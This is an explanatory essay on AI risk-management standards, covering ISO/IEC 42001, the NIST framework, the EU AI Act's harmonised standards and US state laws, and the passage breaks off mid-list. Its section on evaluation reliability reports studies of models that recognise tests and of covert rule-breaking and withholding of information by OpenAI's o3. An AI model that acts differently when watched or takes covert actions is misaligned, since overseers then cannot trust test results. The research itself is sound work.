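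Two auditors should agree on whether a company meets many of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, because they can see whether it has an AI policy, has audited itself and has kept the results. They may disagree on whether its staff have "appropriate" training. Clause 6 also requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when a company repeats it. Auditors can check consistency by comparing old and new assessments, but to check validity they need an independent measure of the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has no companion document that sets out test steps, as ISO/IEC 24759 does for cryptographic modules.

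None of the AI documents sets a limit on risk. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and advises organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no guidelines exist. It comes closest to a limit in a passage reproduced in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), which says that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should stop developing and using the system until it can manage the risks. But the organisation itself judges whether those conditions are met.

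Choosing NIST's document over ISO's would make little difference to who sets the limit on acceptable risk. NIST has matched its subcategories to the clauses of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It paired the subcategory on deciding how much risk management is needed, "based on the organization's risk tolerance", with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment.

No clause lets a regulator replace a value, but the documents do take account of the law. NIST advises organisations to follow existing regulations on risk criteria and tolerance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A legal limit on a particular risk should therefore become part of the company's own criteria, even if the regulator does not change the standard.

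NIST's framework also allows profiles, which adapt it to a setting or technology. The generative AI supplement is one, and in April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another on critical infrastructure. A regulator could write a profile for its sector and make parts of it binding. But NIST defines a profile as reflecting the risk tolerance of the framework's user, so a regulator would have to depart from that definition to impose a limit on risk.

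### An invented example: one hiring system, two verdicts

Suppose that Firm A and Firm B buy the same AI system to shortlist job applicants. Each tests it on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications. The system selects 300 of the men and 225 of the women for interview. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives

22.5% ÷ 30% = 0.75.

Under its risk criteria, Firm A rejects any ratio below 0.90, so it ranks the risk as high, and its managers refuse to use the system until the supplier has fixed it. Firm B accepts any ratio of 0.70 or more, so it records the risk as acceptable, a director approves that decision, and the firm starts using the system. For every 10,000 qualified women who apply to Firm B, 750 fewer get an interview than would if the system selected women at the same rate as men.

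Both firms conform to the risk assessment clause of ISO/IEC 42001. Each has written criteria and a repeatable process. Each considered the consequences for itself, for applicants and for society, estimated the likelihood, compared the result with its criteria and kept a record. An auditor might think Firm B's limit is too low, but the clause gives no figure that would support an objection.

The auditor could test the system against a figure if the law set one. In 1978 US agencies adopted guidelines under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. If a binding rule set the minimum ratio at 0.80, Firm B's system would fail. Even without such a rule, a court could find that Firm B had discriminated, even if its auditor had approved its management system.

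### What a certificate shows

Companies can already pay an auditor to certify them to ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The added requirements apply to certifiers of AI management systems and cover matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how long they should spend on an audit.

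Certification usually follows a three-year cycle. The auditor first reviews the company's documents, then interviews people and samples records to check whether staff follow those documents. If the company corrects any serious failures, it receives a certificate. The auditor returns for shorter visits each year and carries out a full audit before renewing the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 should make auditors more consistent, but it cannot supply the limits that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Firm A and Firm B could therefore both obtain certificates from the same competent auditor. Speeki, which sells services in this field, cautions that certification covers the management system and does not mean anyone has approved or validated each AI system.

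The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. A certificate for one product line is not evidence about the rest of the business, so a buyer needs to read the certificate's scope and, if possible, the statement of applicability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. A customer can infer from it that an outside auditor found a working process for managing AI risks within the stated scope, but not how any later Claude model performed in safety tests.

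A FIPS 140-3 certificate is much more specific than a certificate for an AI management system, because it covers a single tested product. AI management system certificates also lack the government review that cryptographic modules receive. Their main value to a regulator may be that a certified company should have records for inspectors to examine and named people accountable for them.

### A sketch of a rule that fills the gaps

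A regulator could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and supply the missing parts itself. The following sketch, also invented, would apply to employers that use AI to screen job applicants:

| Subject | Under ISO/IEC 42001 | Under the sketch rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Companies normally use the latest | December 2023 edition only, incorporated by reference | Fixed references in all three regulators' rules |
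| Risk criteria (6.1.1) | Company sets them | No group's selection rate may fall below 0.80 of the highest group's, and managers may not accept a greater difference | CPSC limit on gaps beside crib mattresses |
| Controls (6.1.3) | Company chooses and gives reasons | Impact assessment, validation, event logs and a channel for reporting harm are mandatory | POSIX options that NIST made mandatory |
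| Timing (8.2) | "Planned intervals" or significant changes | Before first use, after every change of model and at least once a year | NRC condition on how often inspectors renew their certification |
| Test method | Company defines it | Method published by the regulator | CPSC test with a shrunken sheet |
| Assessor | Company audits itself and may hire a certifier | Independent laboratory accepted by the regulator, which receives every report | CPSC laboratories and FIPS 140-3 reviews |

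The text might begin, in the style of the CPSC's rule, "Each employer must comply with clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with the following exceptions." The regulator would also have to define the systems covered. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its AI terminology from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, while US agencies have begun to write about "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's overview page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), although the risk framework listed there has kept its name.

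The test method would need as much care as the limit. In the invented example, the measured ratio was 0.75, but a sample of 1,000 applications per group leaves considerable uncertainty. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the selection rates of men and women, and *n* the number of applications from each group. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval multiplies and divides the measured ratio by

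exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n* *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n* *p*₂)]).

The results for the hiring system are:

| Applications per group | Measured ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.47 to 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.79 |

Only the largest test shows with reasonable confidence that the true ratio is below 0.80. A rule that set the limit but not the sample size would let an employer run a small test and argue that the result was inconclusive. Such a rule would also have to specify whether the measured ratio or the whole confidence interval must meet the limit, who chooses the test applications, and how to establish that applicants are equally qualified.

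Even then, a single ratio would miss some harms. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The mandatory impact assessment might catch such a problem, but the inspector would again have to judge whether the company had assessed it properly.

In this sketch, the regulator would also not have to write its own rules on policies, responsibilities, records, audits and corrective action, because the standard covers them in Clauses 4 to 10, which fill about twelve pages in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. The regulator would still have the harder tasks of setting the limit, designing the test and finding assessors.

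Some regulators may prefer not to set binding limits. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of superintelligence. It includes testing, independent challenge and tiers of risk. The OCC labels the tiers "illustrative", so examiners can adapt them to each bank, but this makes it harder for a bank to know in advance what will satisfy them.

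### How reliable AI evaluations are

The hiring rule depends on a simple measure that employers and agencies have used for decades, but many other risks have no such measure. NIST's 2023 framework describes a lack of consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It warns that developers can game measurements and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. The 2024 supplement calls the science of AI measurement and safety generally immature.

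For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare language models. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, and many did not clearly define the ability they set out to measure. A regulator that wrote a minimum benchmark score into a rule could therefore enforce a difference that was partly chance, or a score that had little to do with the risk.

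A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect accuracy 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. The models tested are now old, so the result shows that models could recognise tests in 2025, but not how well current models do.

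Some models comment openly on being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. Such comments alert the evaluator, but a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would be harder to detect.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, investigated whether a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments indicated that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement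 might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Cryptographic testing largely avoids this problem. A correct implementation of AES gives the same output for the same input and key, whether a laboratory or a customer supplies them, and the tester knows the right output in advance. An assessor of an AI model can often rely on neither, so a pass is weaker evidence of how the model will behave later.

The US government is working on better methods. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a new NIST platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping test data private makes it less likely that a developer has trained a model on the answers, although the model may still detect that it is being tested. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift,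 or how much a system increases what people can do.

A regulator could cite methods like these once they are ready. For now, requiring companies to run specified tests, report the results and explain any failures would be less risky than treating a passing score as proof of safety. The regulator could also require monitoring after release to check whether the test results hold up in real use.

### Is acceptable risk a technical question?

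Better measurement would help a regulator determine how large a risk is, but not how much of it people should have to bear. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) objects to leaving such decisions to standards bodies. It argues that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the Act, although they have little experience with fundamental rights and civil society groups have little influence over them.

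In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard questions about fairness, but that standards recording only what everyone already agrees on leave those questions to developers and users while giving the public a false sense of safety. ISO/IEC 42001 fits the second description well, because its committee left each company to decide how much discrimination a hiring system may produce.

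Others see more value in process standards, which cover how companies work. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues that international standards could spread safe practices between companies and countries, partly because market pressure encourages companies to adopt them. *AI Certification* (Cihon and colleagues, 2021) adds that customers and the public cannot easily observe how a company develops AI, and that a credible certificate could give them some of that information and reward companies that do the work well. On this view, a process standard can be useful without settling what counts as fair, because a company that must assess its systems, record its reasons and name a responsible manager may find problems it would otherwise have missed.

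Evidence from environmental management gives this argument some support. ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, requires a management system without setting limits on harm. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their toxic emissions more than they otherwise would have. But *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the benefit depended on how well a facility put the standard into practice, which a certificate does not reliably show.

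The comparison may also make the effects of AI standards seem easier to check than they are. US factories must report many of their toxic releases to the government, which publishes the figures, so neighbours and researchers can see whether a certified plant pollutes less. There is no comparable public record of the harm that AI systems cause, so a company could run a well-documented process for years without outsiders learning whether it had reduced harm.

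Both sides could accept an arrangement like the one in the sketch rule, in which a private committee describes the process and a public authority sets the limit. NIST did something similar when it set its own minimum key size for the privately specified RSA method. That was also a judgement about acceptable risk, but it was less contentious because cryptographers broadly agreed on how to estimate the effort an attack would take, and the agencies bound by the decision wanted their own data protected. In hiring, the employer gains from a cheaper shortlist while rejected applicants bear most of the harm, so the employer has less reason to choose a strict limit.

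The division is imperfect because choosing what to measure also involves values. A hiring system can select men and women at equal rates and still wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men. A committee that specified only selection rates or only wrongful rejections as the measure would influence the outcome before the regulator chose a limit. The regulator would therefore need to approve the measure as well as choose the limit.

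Laux and colleagues propose a different remedy, ethical disclosure by default. Standards would require companies to run minimum tests and publish the results, so that people with the legitimacy to make the decision would have the facts. A regulator could add this to ISO/IEC 42001 by requiring companies to publish their impact assessments and risk criteria. Firm B would then have to publish both its ratio of 0.75 and its limit of 0.70, and applicants, unions and courts could challenge either.

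## How the EU AI Act uses standards

In the sketch rule, a regulator takes a private standard and adds its own limits and tests. In the European Union, legislators instead set general requirements first, and private standards bodies then write technical details to match. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, and the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies the method to AI.

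The Act relies on standards most in its requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment and is covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

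A standard goes through six steps before it has legal effect under the AI Act:

1. Legislators write "essential requirements" into the law. These state the results to achieve but not the technical means. For high-risk AI they are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
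2. The European Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first request on AI, M/593, in 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 it replaced that request with a new one, M/613, to match the adopted text.
3. A committee drafts the standard. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies.
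4. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment in an "enquiry". Their national members then normally hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard fulfils the request and covers the legal requirements.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. The standard remains optional, unlike a compulsory FIPS.

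Suppose the supplier of the hiring system in the earlier example follows only the EU standard on quality management. Authorities would presume that its quality management is adequate, but the supplier would still have to show that its data and the system's accuracy meet the Act's requirements. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. A standards committee could set one, but Laux and colleagues think standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide that kind of question.

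Suppliers of hiring systems assess their own conformity, whether or not a standard exists. Standards can matter more to manufacturers of products under Annex I, because some product laws let them avoid an independent assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows this for products that contain high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or an official substitute, that cover all the essential requirements for AI. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay for an independent assessment if a single standard is missing.

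### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to have a quality management system. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, so it examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 would meet this requirement.

The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Commission told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in what their management systems are meant to achieve. The Ombudsman has since asked for more openness in the development of EU standards for AI.

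The two texts define risk very differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which an organisation considers in relation to its own AI objectives, so a delayed product launch could be a risk. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces part of the draft European standard on quality management, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury, interference with people's fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, so a delayed launch would not count.

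In October 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argued in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards for the Act should deal with the risks AI systems pose to people, whereas international work had concentrated on risks to an organisation's objectives. It also wanted standards that apply to particular systems and products, not just to the organisation behind them.

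This objection is fair but can be overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to consider the consequences for people. The company can then, however, accept a risk that the law would not allow. Article 17 requires a management system that keeps each high-risk AI system within the law, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide what its management system is for.

The FDA faced a similar mismatch with ISO 13485 and solved it by replacing definitions in its own regulation. The Commission has no equivalent power over a harmonised standard. European standards bodies can adapt an international text, but then a private committee makes the changes. In this case, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard.

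### EN 18286 from draft to citation

The result was EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. JTC 21's draft went out for public enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks technology regulation. On 14 October the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

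CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard was cited three months after its adoption, but about three years after the Commission sent its first request in 2023.

The draft of EN 18286 borrows heavily from existing management standards. It has clauses on management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation, and an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work. The main difference is in purpose, because quality in the draft means complying with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, it includes meeting customers' expectations.

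The draft requires a provider to identify the legal requirements for its systems, decide which systems the quality management system covers and write a strategy for compliance. For each essential requirement, the provider must choose one or more of four approaches:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal;
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if standards are missing or inadequate;
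- another standard;
- a different technical solution, including one of its own.

In the draft's example, a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors develops its own solution after a detailed risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets companies choose their controls, but here the company has to show that its choice meets a legal requirement rather than its own criteria.

#### Annex ZA

Every harmonised standard that the Commission cites for the Act has an annex that links its clauses to the law. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, which covers Article 17 and Article 11 (on technical documentation). Companies and authorities can use the annex to see which legal duties the standard addresses, and so how far the presumption of conformity can extend.

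The table below illustrates the links by matching the subjects in the two articles to clause headings in the October 2025 draft. The final text numbers some clauses differently.

| Subject in the Act | Provision | Clause of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 11 | 8.7 Product documentation |
| Strategy for complying with the law | Article 17(1)(a) | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
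| Design and design control | Article 17(1)(b) | 8.3 Inception, design and development |
| Testing and validation | Article 17(1)(d) | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Data management | Article 17(1)(f) | 8.5 Data management |
| Risk management | Article 17(1)(g) | 8.1 Actions to address risks |
| Monitoring after sale | Article 17(1)(h) | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
| Reporting serious incidents | Article 17(1)(i) | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |
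| Communication with authorities and others | Article 17(1)(j) | 7.3 Communication |
| Record-keeping | Article 17(1)(k) | 4.5 Documented information |
| Resources and security of supply | Article 17(1)(l) | 7.1 Resources and 9.2 Supply chain |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Article 17(1)(m) | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |

NIST similarly matched the subcategories of its risk framework to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, but that comparison has no legal effect. A US regulator that wanted to offer a safe harbour could use a table like Annex ZA to specify which duties compliance with a standard satisfies.

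It is unclear whether the presumption of conformity under Article 40 covers Article 17. In the recitals of its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 11 but not Article 17. However, the Commission discussed with the Ombudsman whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, and the Digital Omnibus refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains that article. A company that relied on EN 18286 in court might still have to argue that the presumption covers Article 17.

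EN 18286 also came out before prEN 18228, the planned risk management standard it was written to work with ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). The draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from prEN 18228, which was then only a working draft. EN 18286 includes these definitions in its own text, so companies can use it alone. But if JTC 21 changes them before it finishes prEN 18228, the two standards could define risk differently.

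### What the Commission can change

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has a role before, during and after drafting. It writes the request, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and advisers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or draft text.

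In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. They used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which says among other things that:

- the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- tests should be reproducible, so that a company can show objectively that it complies;
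- requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

ISO/IEC 42001 would do badly on this checklist, because under it each company sets its own risk criteria. EN 18286 also fits the last point poorly, since a quality management standard is largely about how a company works. The Commission presumably accepted this because Article 17 requires a quality management system.

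Once a standard is finished, the Commission can cite it, cite it with a restriction or refuse to cite it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere" in the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law.

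US agencies have much more freedom to alter a text:

| | NIST, with a FIPS | European Commission, with a harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually a finished industry standard, or its own text | A request for a standard that supports a particular law |
| During drafting | Staff can take part in the committee's technical work | Officials observe and advise, without a vote |
| If it dislikes a provision | Can change or replace it in the FIPS | Can restrict or refuse the citation, or ask for a revision |
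| If no standard is good enough | Can write its own | Can adopt common specifications, under conditions |
| Legal effect | Can bind federal agencies | Voluntary for companies, with a presumption of conformity |

The Commission can use a restriction to exclude a weak clause from the presumption, but it cannot write a better one, whereas the CPSC could do so for crib mattresses. The Commission influences the standard earlier, through the wording of its request, its comments on drafts and the threat of refusal. Refusal is disruptive when companies are already waiting for the standard.

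#### The *James Elliott* ruling

The Commission's duty to supervise standards comes partly from a lawsuit over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin, which cracked because the stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The company sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, although a private body had written it.

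In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard. It held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal was part of EU law, because the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference, and because following the standard had legal consequences. The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not settle whether the stone was good enough to satisfy the sales contract. By the same reasoning, an AI company that followed a harmonised standard could still lose a contract case over a faulty system.

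The ruling made the Commission more accountable for standards it does not write. The Commission has since revised its template for requesting standards, given its officials guidance on checking them, and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It argues that drafts and uncited standards are not part of EU law. Since the later *Public.Resource.Org* ruling, that distinction also affects public access.

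The EU therefore separates supervising standards from writing them more than the United States does. When NIST changes a standard in a FIPS, the public can hold the government responsible for the changed text. If EN 18286 contains a poor technical choice that is compatible with the Act, the Commission can say that CEN and CENELEC made the choice, even though the standard is now part of EU law.

### The standards still to come

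The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. EN 18286, which covers one of them, appeared in the summer of 2026. At that time, CEN and CENELEC had published no standards for the other nine.

| Area | Article of the Act | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, a working draft in October 2025 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | In preparation |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 | In preparation |
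| Transparency and information for users | 13 | In preparation |
| Human oversight | 14 | In preparation |
| Accuracy | 15 | In preparation |
| Robustness | 15 | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282, a draft available by July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In preparation |

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026. JTC 21 also plans CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will explain how the standards fit together but will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

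The remaining areas include the hardest ones. A committee can describe a good quality management system without settling how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to test whether human oversight works. The standards on accuracy, robustness and risk will have to deal with the weak measurement methods that NIST and Bean et al. describe, or leave the choice of measure to each provider. Leaving it to providers would conflict with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

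The work was late well before EN 18286 appeared. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes the exceptional measures their technical boards took that October to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the result of the public enquiry was positive.

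These shortcuts could let the first edition of a standard gain legal effect with known faults. If the standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see every draft, that the enquiry stays open to all, and that the measures are temporary. EN 18286 went through a formal vote, so it does not show how well the faster route works.

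### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission can adopt them if the standards bodies refuse its request or miss the deadline, or if their standards do not meet the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

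The power resembles NIST's fallback of writing its own cryptographic standard. The Commission can draw on technical staff in its AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, but it has less experience than NIST and would be writing detailed AI standards for the first time.

The Commission has so far avoided adopting common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus still listed common specifications as delayed, which indicates that the Commission had adopted none for high-risk AI by then.

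The Commission has practical reasons for holding back. It says it values the consensus of industry and society behind a standard, and a competing text could lead experts to stop work on the private standard. But a fallback that the Commission is reluctant to use puts little pressure on a slow committee.

### How late standards delayed the law

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

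| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union gave late standards as a main reason for the delay. It also cited the lack of common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the rules, so the original date might have been postponed even with better standards.

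The Act did not make its requirements depend on standards, and the draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are written so that assessors can apply them without harmonised standards. Legislators nevertheless concluded that applying the rules without technical support would cost companies too much, so in practice a private committee's timetable helped determine when the law took effect.

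The delay also reduces the number of systems the law will cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling identical units. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

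FIPS 140-3 was also years late, but the delay had less serious consequences because agencies kept using FIPS 140-2 while NIST decided what to do with the ISO/IEC text. The EU had no earlier AI standard to use in the meantime. A regulator can avoid this problem by adopting an existing standard, as NIST usually does, or by writing minimum requirements that apply until a better text is ready.

The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if standards are late again. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. These are to build on standards already cited under each law. For a manufacturer of AI-based medical devices, a joint standard could reduce duplicate tests and paperwork, but JTC 21 first has to finish the standards it would build on.

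### A code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate obligations under the Act. JTC 21's current programme concerns high-risk systems, so these providers rely on a code of practice instead. The Commission has endorsed the code, and providers can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

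A code of practice is quicker to produce than a standard because it does not need a standardisation request, an enquiry or a vote by national standards bodies. But it carries less legal weight. The Digital Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so it removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act. The Commission must still assess whether the code covers the obligations and publish its conclusion.

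Parts of the code resemble a management system standard. Commitment 8 requires providers of the models with the most serious risks to assign responsibility for overseeing and owning risk, for supporting and monitoring its management, and for providing assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

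The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers should interpret these duties and offers a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities. The checklist could show assessors what to look for under the code, which is part of what ISO/IEC 24759 does for cryptographic modules, but assessors could still disagree about whether a provider's risk culture is healthy.

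## How US AI laws and policies refer to standards

Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so most of the links between US AI law and standards come from state legislatures. Colorado's first AI law measured a company's conduct against named standards. California's law is less demanding and only requires a company to explain how it uses standards of its own choosing.

### Colorado's abandoned safe harbour

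Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state AI law, in 2024. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The law required companies using such systems to run a reasonable risk management programme. One measure of reasonableness was "the guidance and standards set forth in the latest version" of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework (quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

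The law also rewarded companies for following these documents. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* describes two "strong safe harbors". If a company met its duties under the law, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that found and corrected a violation also had a complete defence if it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado thus used the same standards in both a binding requirement and a safe harbour.

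The statute sensibly named the harm to prevent and left the process to the standards. But it set no limit on how unequal a system's results could be, so both firms in the earlier hiring example might have argued that their programmes were reasonable, despite their different risk criteria.

The safe harbour never took effect. Legislators failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In a special session that August, they moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change its substance (BABL AI, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, in a later update). xAI then challenged the law. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general had also confirmed that he would not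 enforce the original law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation and notes that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments.

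From 1 January 2027, a company must instead tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days. They can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person reconsider the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn more about the hiring system under this law than under ISO/IEC 42001, but the employer would not have to set risk criteria. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the new duties, but the law no longer requires a risk management programme that those rules could tie to a standard.

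### Texas's narrow defence

Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, does not require companies to manage risk. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Standards appear only in a defence. A court may not find a company liable if it discovers a violation through:

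- feedback from a developer, a user of the system or someone else who believes a violation has occurred;
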